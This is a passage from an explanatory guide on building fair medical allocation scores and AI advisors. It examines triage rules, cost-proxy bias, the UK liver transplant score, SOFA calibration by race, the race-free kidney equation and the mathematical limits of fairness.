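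The Pittsburgh guidelines leave out long-term life expectancy because ranking by it would penalise people who have shorter lives because of disability or social inequality. They leave out quality of life because there is no widely accepted way to measure it that is fair to disabled people. As a result, a patient with 3 years to live has the same priority as a patient with 30, other things being equal. Some ethics panels also dropped life-years, and a simulation in Atlanta tested the effect of removing five-year survival from a triage rule.

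Leaving out life expectancy saves fewer years of life. Tossing a coin between the patient with 3 years to live and the patient with 30 saves 16.5 years on average, while always choosing the second saves 30. The rule also changes priority abruptly at twelve months, so a patient with 11 months to live loses priority to one with 13, who ties with someone who has decades. Pittsburgh deliberately gives clinicians no list of conditions that count as fatal within a year, because clinicians might apply it as a blanket judgement, but software would need an explicit cut-off.

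The Pittsburgh rules bring age back as a tiebreaker, so a 45-year-old would get priority over an 85-year-old with a similar score. This restores some of the effect of counting life-years, but it treats a rich and a poor 45-year-old alike, which a forecast of their remaining years would not. The guidelines justify the tiebreaker on the grounds that younger people have more stages of life yet to live through, and add that it should help racial and ethnic minorities, who were dying of COVID-19 at younger ages.

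Even survival to discharge is partly shaped by disadvantage, because poorer patients and patients of colour tend to arrive sicker. Pittsburgh therefore used a short horizon and also corrected for neighbourhood deprivation.

### Prognosis and benefit

Prognosis is a patient's chance of surviving if treated, while the benefit in the formula is that chance minus the patient's chance of surviving without treatment. For Eva and Frank the two are equal, because neither would survive without a ventilator. They differ for resources such as monitored beds or transplants, because some patients do well without treatment.

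Suppose two patients with pneumonia need the same monitored bed. The better-off patient has a 50% chance of survival on an ordinary ward and 80% in the bed. The poorer patient, who also has badly controlled heart disease, has a 20% chance on the ward and 65% in the bed. Ranking by prognosis gives the bed to the better-off patient, whose chance of survival in it is higher. Ranking by benefit gives it to the poorer patient, even without giving that patient extra weight, because the bed raises their chance of survival by 45 percentage points, compared with 30 for the other.

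Ranking patients by benefit will not always favour disadvantaged people. If the heart disease also made treatment less effective, leaving the poorer patient with only a 40% chance in the bed, the gain would shrink to 20 points and the better-off patient would rank higher on both measures. Disadvantage raises a patient's benefit when it mainly worsens the outcome without treatment, and lowers it when it mainly worsens the outcome with treatment. A builder has to find out which effect is happening locally.

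Predicting how much a patient would benefit from a bed is harder than predicting prognosis, because no patient both gets the bed and goes without it. The advisor must estimate the missing outcome from other patients, and doctors may have had reasons for treating those patients differently. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe a model from decades ago that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care. An advisor that took the low figure as their risk without intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered it. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

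### Cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied an American algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. It was one of the most widely used algorithms for choosing patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. It used patients' past insurance claims, but not their race, to predict what their care would cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

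The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The algorithm's predictions were well calibrated for cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients, who had poorer access to care, cost about $1,800 a year less.

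In the better-known of two estimates, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the disparity, but a new model would not achieve it, since no model predicts illness perfectly. The researchers also trained new models on the same data to test the effect of changing the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

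Changing the target gave no group priority. In the allocation formula, every weight stays at 1 and only the measure of benefit changes. A White patient from a poor rural county, with five illnesses and few medical bills, would move up for the same reason. So someone who believes in neutral prediction can accept the change without compromising that view, as long as they agree that the programme exists to help sick people. An insurer that wanted only to cut next year's spending could defend cost as its target, and the argument would then be about the programme's purpose.

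The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same pattern. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The case is still a standard warning. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, counts it among three well-documented failures of AI in medicine and suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that the people running such systems understood them too poorly. If she is right about this case, the missing knowledge was modest, because a buyer with no statistics could have asked what the "risk score" predicted.

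### The UK's liver score

A short horizon protected Frank. In Britain's scheme for allocating livers, a short horizon has done the opposite for young adults.

Until 2018, the local transplant centre had the first offer of a donated liver and gave it to the sickest suitable patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how a working group set up in 2013 compared several alternatives to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group chose transplant benefit, which is expected survival with a particular liver minus expected survival without a transplant. Since March 2018, a computer has calculated a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, and the liver goes first to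 the patient at the top of the national list. The score covers livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, and transplant centres still choose who receives most of the others.

The score counts survival only up to five years, so it can misjudge who would gain more years from a transplant. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 6 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The transplant would add 34 years for the 30-year-old and 14 for the 65-year-old. Within the first five years, though, the 30-year-old gains nothing and the 65-year-old gains 4 years.

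Modelling based on patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit shows how this works with the real formula. The figures are medians, and the maximum possible score is five years, or about 1,826 days.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity on the older UK scale | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
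| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the older measure, but the older group's score was nearly twice as high. Predicted survival with a transplant hardly differs, because about 85% of patients live at least five years after one. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the score therefore mostly measures how soon people would die without a transplant, although its developers had presented survival after a transplant as a main reason for the new system.

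BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Scottish modelling supports a weaker version of this claim. Many younger patients needed very severe disease before an offer became likely, while some older patients could score high enough for an offer before they were ill enough to join the list.

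In 2015, a patient group had warned the scheme's designers that a five-year limit would understate what young adults stood to gain. The designers had picked five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up data were not. Public descriptions of the scheme then listed its 28 inputs, so readers could see that the score used age but not that the five-year limit made age count against the young. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, discovered this using a web version of the calculator, after the health service had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand how it worked.

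The score had a separate fault that did come from bad prediction. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) showed that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, using different data. For about three years, until a revision in 2022, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. A reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues cites a defence of the scheme, that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify a lower score for some of them, but it doesn't explain why a cancer diagnosis should increase predicted survival without a transplant.

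NHS Blood and Transplant responded to the criticism by telling BBC News that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of the scheme's first two years, found that fewer people died on the waiting list and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became similar across ages, which a defender could reasonably call fair to older patients.

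The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports between 6% and 12% in the years since. The scheme also began sharing livers nationally on the day it introduced the score, so the early improvement may be partly due to the wider sharing. Counting deaths also doesn't settle whether the target was right. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists increasing life-years among the scheme's aims, and a score that ignores every year after the fifth is poorly suited to that.

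A formal review finished in 2025. Its draft recommendations proposed a score based on need, with age no longer used as an unadjusted factor, and a right of appeal. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, welcomed the draft in *NLOS*. Doctors often diagnose this liver disease in people's twenties or thirties. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

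In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, is one of the two people leading it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that its statisticians were still examining the likely effects in November, and the policy in force since October 2025 still describes offering by benefit. At the end of 2025, the NHS had accepted that the scheme needed redesigning but was still using the score.

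A score based on need would probably treat young and old more alike, since the two groups in the Scottish data were equally ill. But it would no longer aim to send livers where they add the most life, and it would face the objections to treating the sickest first.

The draft also suggests including quality of life, which Pittsburgh rejected as unfair to disabled people. The two positions are compatible because counting quality of life after treatment lowers the priority of someone with a permanent disability, while counting it during the wait raises the priority of someone whom a new liver would relieve of years of suffering.

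### Two questions for any target

The liver score had two faults that call for different remedies. We can tell them apart by asking which would remain if the advisor predicted its target perfectly. The odd result for cancer patients would disappear, because an accurate forecast would not predict longer survival for someone because they had a tumour. The penalty on young adults would remain, because it comes from the target's five-year limit. The cost algorithm's bias would also remain, because it comes from predicting spending.

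Almost any health outcome a model might predict depends on past access to care, so it is useful to find out how. Past access can affect the record without affecting the need, as happened with medical costs. The builder should then look for a measure closer to need and check that measure too, since a count of diagnosed illnesses also leaves out people who have never had a diagnosis.

Past access to care can also change the outcome itself. Frank's untreated diabetes has shortened his life, and measuring life-years more accurately won't change that. A hospital that objects to ranking him lower for this reason can predict survival over a shorter period, as Pittsburgh did, or keep using life-years and give him a weight for disadvantage. The shorter period also helps a wealthy patient with an inherited disease that shortens life, while the weight would help only patients the hospital counts as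 disadvantaged.

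## Checking whether predictions are wrong for some groups

An advisor can aim at the right outcome and still predict it badly for some people. In the hospital with 20 patients and 10 ventilators, ranking by chance of survival gave all ten ventilators to patients with a predicted 80% chance and turned away six patients from the worse-off area, each with a predicted chance of 50%. Suppose two of those six actually had a 90% chance. With correct predictions, the hospital would have given ventilators to those two and to eight of the ten patients at 80%, and expected survivors would have risen from 8.0 to 8.2.

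If the hospital drew lots for those eight machines, expected survivors from the worse-off area would rise from 3.2 to about 4.4, and those from the better-off area would fall from 4.8 to about 3.8. So the repair should appeal both to people who want to correct for disadvantage and to those who favour neutral prediction. The two patients who lose a machine would be replaced by people with a better chance of survival, so the hospital can give them the same reason it gives everyone else it turns away.

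### How to run the check

To check whether a score is wrong for some groups, an analyst takes past patients' scores on arrival and compares death rates between groups at each score. If a 7 carries the same risk for everyone, death rates among patients who scored 7 should differ between groups only by chance. The check compares groups because each patient either lives or dies, so a hospital can't tell from one patient's outcome whether that patient had a 90% chance of survival.

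This check works best with records from a time without rationing. If a hospital had refused ventilators to patients with high scores, many of them would have died because they didn't get one, and their deaths would make the scores look accurate. The analyst should also find out whether one group more often had orders limiting treatment, because patients with such orders die more often than others with the same score.

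Errors do the most harm near the cut-offs, where even a small one can deprive a patient of a machine. Under Pennsylvania's bands, a patient who scores 6 but has the risk of a typical patient at 5 is placed a tier too low. Even a large error may change nothing in the middle of a band, and a patient who scores 3 but has the risk of a typical patient at 2 is in the top tier either way.

Where patients were treated also matters. Suppose that, among patients who score 7, 10% die at one hospital and 20% at another, whichever district they come from. If 80 of 100 west-district patients go to the first hospital and 20 to the second, and the numbers are reversed for the east district, 12% of the west's patients die and 18% of the east's. In the pooled records, the score appears to overstate the risk of west-district patients, but within each hospital a 7 means the same risk for both districts. If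 each hospital rations its own machines, the score needs no correction for district.

Small samples can hide a real error. If 3.8% of one group and 2.7% of another die, a hospital with 500 patients in each group would expect about 19 and 14 deaths, a difference that chance could easily produce. A single hospital will often have to pool its records with those of other hospitals and then compare patients within each hospital.

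### What the records show about SOFA

Miller and colleagues ran this check on their 111,885 stays from 233 intensive care units at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They calculated each patient's SOFA score from the day before and the day after admission, and compared Black and White patients within the same hospital. Both groups had a median score of 4, and the middle half of each scored between 2 and 6. Under Pennsylvania's bands, the two groups also fell into the tiers in almost the same proportions, but their death rates differed.

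| SOFA score | Share of White patients | Share of Black patients | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 68.0% | 66.9% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–8 | 19.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Within hospitals, Black patients had lower odds of dying than White patients in the same tier, by 35% in the top tier and 22% in the bottom tier (the odds are the number who die divided by the number who survive). In the 9–11 band, Black patients died slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Black patients were more likely to be receiving full treatment (94% versus 90%), but the overall pattern held among patients without treatment limits.

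Miller and colleagues then raised the cut-offs for Black patients until those who qualified for a machine had the same adjusted odds of dying as the White patients who qualified. This took two points under all three systems they tested. They counted the Black patients who scored within that two-point margin as wrongly given lower priority. Under Pennsylvania's bands, these patients accounted for 15.6% of Black patients' stays in a severe shortage, 6.5% in an intermediate one and 2.3% in a mild one. The last figure is small because few patients score 12 or more, but these were over half of the Black patients the rule would have turned away.

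These figures probably overstate how many patients a neutral rule would move. Miller and colleagues matched the average risk of everyone who qualified, but a hospital trying to save the most lives needs to match the risk of patients at the cut-off. By a rough comparison using their published counts, the shift would promote 2,601 Black patients with scores of 6 or 7 in a severe shortage. Of these patients, 9.4% died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same scores, so the score did overstate the Black patients' risk. But only 3.8% of White patients died in the top tier, which the Black patients would join. If that tier had more patients than machines, the hospital would sometimes treat someone with a 9% risk in place of someone with a 4% risk.

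Among White patients, the death rate rose from 11.1% at SOFA scores of 6 and 7 to 16.6% at a score of 8. At that rate of increase, the gap of 1.7 percentage points between Black and White patients corresponds to well under one SOFA point. These are raw rates, and comparing patients within hospitals made the top-tier gap somewhat larger. Still, a builder who copied the two-point shift would correct the gap and add extra priority beyond it. The difference was also small when the researchers treated SOFA as a continuous scale, with Black patients' odds of dying only about 2% lower per point.

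*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) compared SOFA with LAPS2, a score that draws more heavily on laboratory results, in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. About a quarter of the patients were Black. LAPS2 ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.68, and was better calibrated. But both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. According to Ashana in Penn Today, SOFA would have wrongly placed about 9% of all Black patients below the top tier, and these patients made up 81% of the Black patients in the lower tiers. The patients in this study did not have COVID-19, but other researchers have found the same kind of error elsewhere.

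Other severity scores have the same problem as SOFA. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) examined 166,751 patients, some of them from the same database that Miller and colleagues used. One of the scores tested, APACHE IVa, uses 142 variables, including age and chronic illness. It predicted too many deaths for every group, but the excess was largest for Black patients. Actual deaths were 67% of the predicted number for Black patients, 73% for Hispanic patients, 76% for White patients and 77% for Asian patients. The scores' ranking accuracy showed no consistent pattern by ethnicity, so the error showed up only in the calibration check.

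The best evidence on pandemic patients comes from Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*. They used records from 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, and selected the sample so that 90% had COVID-19. They used data from the Chicago area to fit two models, one with only SOFA and one that added age, and then tested both in and around St. Louis.

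| Patients | Died | Predicted from SOFA | Predicted from SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago area, Black | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Chicago area, White | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| St. Louis area, Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| St. Louis area, White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |

SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients in both places. Adding age reduced the overestimate but did not eliminate it. It helped because Black patients tend to become critically ill younger and SOFA does not include age. The errors for different age groups were much larger. In the St. Louis group, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, and 31% died. An audit that compares only racial groups can therefore miss a score's largest errors.

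### Why tier shares and survival can disagree

Many studies of triage rules count how many patients from each group are placed in each tier, which is a different check from comparing survival within a tier. Suppose a hospital sorts 100 patients from each of two districts into two tiers. The table gives the east district's results and two possible results for the west.

| Group of 100 patients | In the top tier | Of whom died | In the lower tier | Of whom died |
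|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60 | 6 (10%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| West, if its patients are sicker | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| West, if the score is wrong | 60 | 3 (5%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |

If the west's patients are sicker, more of them land in the lower tier, but the tiers mean the same thing for both districts and the score is right. If the score is wrong, the tier counts look the same, and we can tell only from the deaths that the west's patients were healthier than the score predicted.

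Similar priority counts across groups therefore don't show that a score is accurate for each group. In *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) used SOFA and chronic illness to score 1,127 patients at two Florida hospitals during the pandemic. They found no association between race and priority, and after adjustment Black and White patients had the same scores on average. This is reassuring about who would have received machines, but they did not compare survival at each score, so the score could still have been wrong for some groups. In the data from Miller and colleagues, the groups' shares in each tier were also almost equal.

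Unequal counts don't prove that a score is biased either. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes 498 intensive care patients whom a hospital system scored during a surge. The proportion of Black patients placed in the lowest priority group was nearly twice that of all other patients. This could mean that the score was biased, that a larger share of the Black patients were gravely ill, or both.

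*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,554 patients hospitalized with COVID-19 at Yale New Haven Health. In the first day, 19% of Black patients reached a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 13% of White patients, yet fewer Black patients died in hospital (11.0% against 14.5%). Roy and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use SOFA to decide who gets care, because it would deny treatment to Black patients whose outcomes were similar to those of White patients.

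Their detailed results are less clear. Among patients who scored below 6, Black patients' odds of dying were about half those of White patients. But the Black patients were younger, with a median age of 62 compared with 75, and the gap disappeared when Roy and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, insurance, language and chronic illness. Much of SOFA's error at Yale may have come from ignoring age. Among patients who scored 6 or more, whom a rule would move down in priority, Black and White patients died at similar rates even before adjustment. That group had only 124 Black and 145 White patients, so the data are consistent with a substantial gap in either direction.

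Tolchin and colleagues studied the same hospital system as Roy and colleagues in nearly the same months, and several researchers worked on both papers. Tolchin and colleagues' finding that more Black patients had high scores should therefore not count as independent confirmation of Roy and colleagues' result.

### Creatinine

Part of the error comes from the blood test for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter out. SOFA adds kidney points as the creatinine level rises. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than White patients with the same kidney score, but 9% higher odds than White patients with the same blood-clotting score. The other four components showed no clear difference.

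SOFA doesn't distinguish sudden kidney failure from long-standing kidney disease. Suppose Grace has had a creatinine level of 2.5 milligrams per decilitre for years, which adds 2 points to her score. She arrives with pneumonia, which adds 4 points for her lungs, so her total of 6 puts her in Pennsylvania's second tier. Hugo, with the same pneumonia and healthy kidneys, scores 4 and is in the top tier. Grace's kidney disease may make her somewhat more likely to die, but not as much as if her kidneys had failed that week.

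Black patients are more likely than White patients to be in Grace's position. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of White patients. Tolchin and colleagues found advanced kidney disease in 16% of Black patients and 7.5% of White patients. In their data, patients with advanced kidney disease had an average SOFA score of 4.7, compared with 2.3 for other patients. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function.

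But creatinine is not the whole explanation. The gap Miller and colleagues found shrank but persisted when they adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. Sarkar and colleagues suggest the problem is more general, because a score measures how far a patient is from normal, when the distance from the patient's own usual state is what matters. Miller and colleagues suggest that long-term hardship may change how the body responds to illness, but their data could not test this.

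### Choosing a repair

The simplest fix is to drop creatinine from the SOFA score. Ashana and colleagues found that this reduced the score's racial error, and a hospital could do it without recording anyone's race. But sudden kidney failure does raise the risk of death, so the shorter score would underestimate the risk for some very sick patients of every race. A better version would score the rise above the patient's usual creatinine. That requires an earlier test result, which patients who rarely see a doctor may not have.

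Replacing SOFA is more ambitious. LAPS2 ranks patients better than SOFA and has a smaller racial error, and adding age to SOFA improves both. Hermsen and colleagues also considered separating SOFA's components or abandoning the score, but warn that the public and health agencies are unlikely to trust a complicated machine-learning model for life-or-death decisions. An allocation advisor that already runs on hospital software can handle the arithmetic, but the hospital still has to explain the result to families. As APACHE IVa shows, more variables don't guarantee that a score is right for every group, so any replacement needs the same check.

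A hospital could instead keep the score and set separate cut-offs for each group, as in Miller and colleagues' two-point shift. This acts directly on the error, and the hospital can test it on its own records. But it applies one correction to everyone in the group, including people whose scores were already right. In the worked example, an audit would show that the six worse-off patients predicted to have a 50% chance of survival actually survive about 63% of the time on average. Correcting all six to 63% would change nothing, because they would still rank below the patients at 80%. Lowering the bar so that all six tied with those patients would be worse, because the hospital would have to draw lots among 16 people and would expect about 7.4 survivors, down from 8.0 before the correction. To raise expected survivors to 8.2, the advisor needs a fact that picks out the two patients whose real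 chance is 90%, such as an old kidney problem that had inflated their scores.

Including race as an input to the model has the same weakness, because subtracting two points from every Black patient's score is the same as raising the cut-off for Black patients by two points. The argument for including race is that a model without it may keep overestimating Black patients' risk, even with age and other variables included, and a patient who loses a ventilator gains nothing from race being left out. But race is a rough stand-in for the factors that change the risk, and their effects can vary between places and over time. Hospital records also sometimes list race incorrectly. Hermsen and colleagues reject including race for practical, social and legal reasons and recommend fixing the underlying model.

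A builder should therefore look first for the missing clinical fact, then for a better score, and consider a group-wide correction only if an error remains and is large enough to measure at the cut-off. Nobody could have found the error without recording patients' race for the audit, which is different from using race to rank them.

### The kidney-function equation

American kidney medicine used race as an input for decades. Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly. Instead, they use an equation to estimate it from creatinine. The result, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is roughly the rate at which the kidneys clean the blood, so a lower figure means worse kidney function. Because Black patients had higher creatinine on average at the same measured function, the equations raised their results. The increase was around 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney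 function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026).

That increase reduced the time some Black patients built up on the transplant list. Patients who aren't yet on dialysis can build up waiting time only when their eGFR is below 20, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the race term got about 21 or 22 with it, and so gained no waiting time until their result without the term fell to about 17.

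The kidney equation and the SOFA score erred in opposite directions, and both disadvantaged Black patients. The equation made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which lowered their place on a list that prioritizes sicker patients. SOFA's kidney points make them look sicker than they are, in a queue that prioritizes healthier patients. A builder therefore needs to know both the direction of an error and the allocation rule to tell whether the error helps or harms a group.

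In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology backed a new equation without race, as Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025) notes. Its creatinine-based estimates still differed from measured kidney function. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed the equation, reported that it underestimated function in Black patients by a median of 3.6 units and overestimated it in others by 3.9. It spread the error more evenly and had smaller errors for Black patients than the old equation with the race term deleted. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduced the difference between the groups, which again favours better measurement over a group correction.

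The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, required race-neutral calculations from July 2022, but the new equation could not restore waiting time that candidates had already lost. In December 2022 its board voted unanimously to make hospitals review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old calculation had held back, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The rule took effect on 5 January 2023. OPTN explains that it gives each eligible candidate the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation. This corrects the earlier error without giving them extra priority.

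In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation (HealthDay, 2026) using national records from January 2022 to June 2025. According to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, more than 21,000 candidates were credited with extra waiting time, 1.7 years on average, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. On ConsultantLive, the kidney specialist Garimella stressed that transplants for other candidates had not fallen. But with a fixed supply of kidneys, moving some people up moves others back. The loss to other candidates may have been spread too thinly to detect, or a rise in donated kidneys may have hidden it.

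The repair reached only people already on the list, and Garimella noted that getting onto it remains the harder step. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes research finding that changing the equation alone is unlikely to bring health equity. Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to progress to kidney failure, and a correct estimate of kidney function does not prevent that.

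In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations called for doctors to use the race-free estimate when choosing drug doses as well. By November, a growing number of medical specialties had moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

### Why no score can pass every fairness test

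Even a fully corrected score will fail some reasonable tests of fairness if one group really does die more often. Suppose an advisor sorts 100 patients from each of two districts into high-risk and low-risk classes. In both districts, 60% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients die, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated for both. The west district has more high-risk patients because its patients arrive sicker.

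| District | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Total deaths | Survivors the advisor had called high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 20 (12 die) | 80 (8 die) | 20 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| West | 50 (30 die) | 50 (5 die) | 35 | 20 of 65 (31%) |

Among patients who would have survived, those in the west district are three times as likely as those in the east to be labeled high-risk and lose priority. Among patients who died, the advisor had labeled 40% low-risk in the east but only 14% in the west. Critics can fairly say that the advisor makes harmful mistakes about survivors more often in the west, though its builders can also fairly say that each label indicates the same risk of death in both districts.

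Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If *p* is a group's death rate, *v* is the share of high-risk patients who die, and *m* is the share of deaths that the advisor had labelled low-risk, then the share of survivors with the high-risk label must be:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For the west, this is 0.35/0.65 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.857, or 31%. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different death rates, their results must differ.

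Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores of any kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered a score that is calibrated in both groups, and asked whether it could also give survivors the same average score in both groups, *x*, and people who die the same average score, *y*. A calibrated score averages out to the group's death rate, so:

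*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*

Given *x* and *y*, only one value of *p* solves this equation, unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Two groups with different death rates therefore can't have the same *x* and *y* unless the score predicts every death and survival with certainty.

Equalising the share of survivors wrongly called high-risk means giving up calibration, and the advisor will then sometimes choose people who are less likely to live. To bring the west's rate down from 31% to the east's 10%, the hospital would have to call only about 16 of the west's 50 high-risk patients high-risk. The other 34 would count as low-risk, although about 60% of them would be expected to die. About 30% of all the west's "low-risk" patients would then die, compared with 10% of the east's. The hospital might have good moral reasons for favouring the west, but it should defend the change as extra priority rather than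 a correction of the score, because the original predictions were accurate.

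## Deciding whether to adjust accurate predictions for disadvantage

Suppose a hospital has corrected its AI advisor so that it predicts the right outcome and its predictions match the death rates in every group. Patients from worse-off areas still rank lower on average because they arrive sicker. If the hospital moves some of them up, it will sometimes give a ventilator to a patient who is less likely to live than the one who would otherwise have received it.

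In the example with 20 patients and 10 ventilators, giving a ventilator to a worse-off patient with a 50% chance of survival instead of a better-off patient with an 80% chance lowers the expected number of survivors from 8.0 to 7.7. On average, the worse-off area gains 0.5 of a life and the better-off area loses 0.8. Because the predictions are accurate, supporters of the change can't justify it by saying the score was wrong. They need another reason why the worse-off patient has the stronger claim.

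### Three patients and one ventilator

Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2022), in *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*, defend an argument, first made in the Journal of Medical Ethics, that uses three invented patients. John, James and Martin are all 55, have equally severe COVID-19 and need the last ventilator in the unit. John is a white accountant with good insurance and alcohol dependence, from a suburb where average life expectancy is 85. James is an unemployed Black sales assistant with poorly controlled high blood pressure, asthma and mild kidney disease. Many people in his neighbourhood die about 25 years earlier than people in John's. Martin, a Black hotel worker on furlough, has severe diabetes and advanced kidney disease.

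New Jersey's rules added points for a high SOFA score to points for a short life expectancy, and patients with the fewest points went first. Schmidt and colleagues score the three men like this:

| | John | James | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA points for kidneys | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SOFA total | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Priority points for the SOFA total | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Priority points for death expected within five years | 0 | 2 | 0 |
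| Total priority points | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Priority group | High | Intermediate | Intermediate |

John gets the ventilator. Martin's score is a point too high, because SOFA gives the full 4 kidney points only when creatinine reaches 5 milligrams per decilitre, and his is 4.1. With the correct SOFA total of 11, he might have joined John in the top group. James's case is stronger, though half of his priority points come from a doctor's estimate that he will die within five years. Schmidt and colleagues doubt such estimates, since 40-year-old men with chronic kidney disease live another 9 to 30 years.

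Schmidt and colleagues trace the higher rate of kidney disease among Black Americans to unequal living conditions and care, and conclude that ranking John first adds to a disadvantage that James and Martin already have. They offer six ways to change the rules.

| Option | Expected effect on James and Martin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose triage teams with more varied backgrounds and expertise in equity | Might spare James the points for life expectancy, but would not help Martin | Teams would probably still treat the kidney points as objective |
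| Set kidney thresholds by race | Puts James level with John and improves Martin's chances | Could support the false idea that race is biological |
| Drop the kidney points | Puts all three men level | Clinicians would resist changing a score they rely on |
| Use another blood marker for kidney function | Leaves both men behind John, because they do have kidney disease | Nobody has validated SOFA with the new marker |
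| Add a weight for neighbourhood disadvantage | Offsets at least the kidney points | Opponents could challenge it in court |
| Drop SOFA altogether | Might help Martin | Life expectancy could count for more, which would hurt James |

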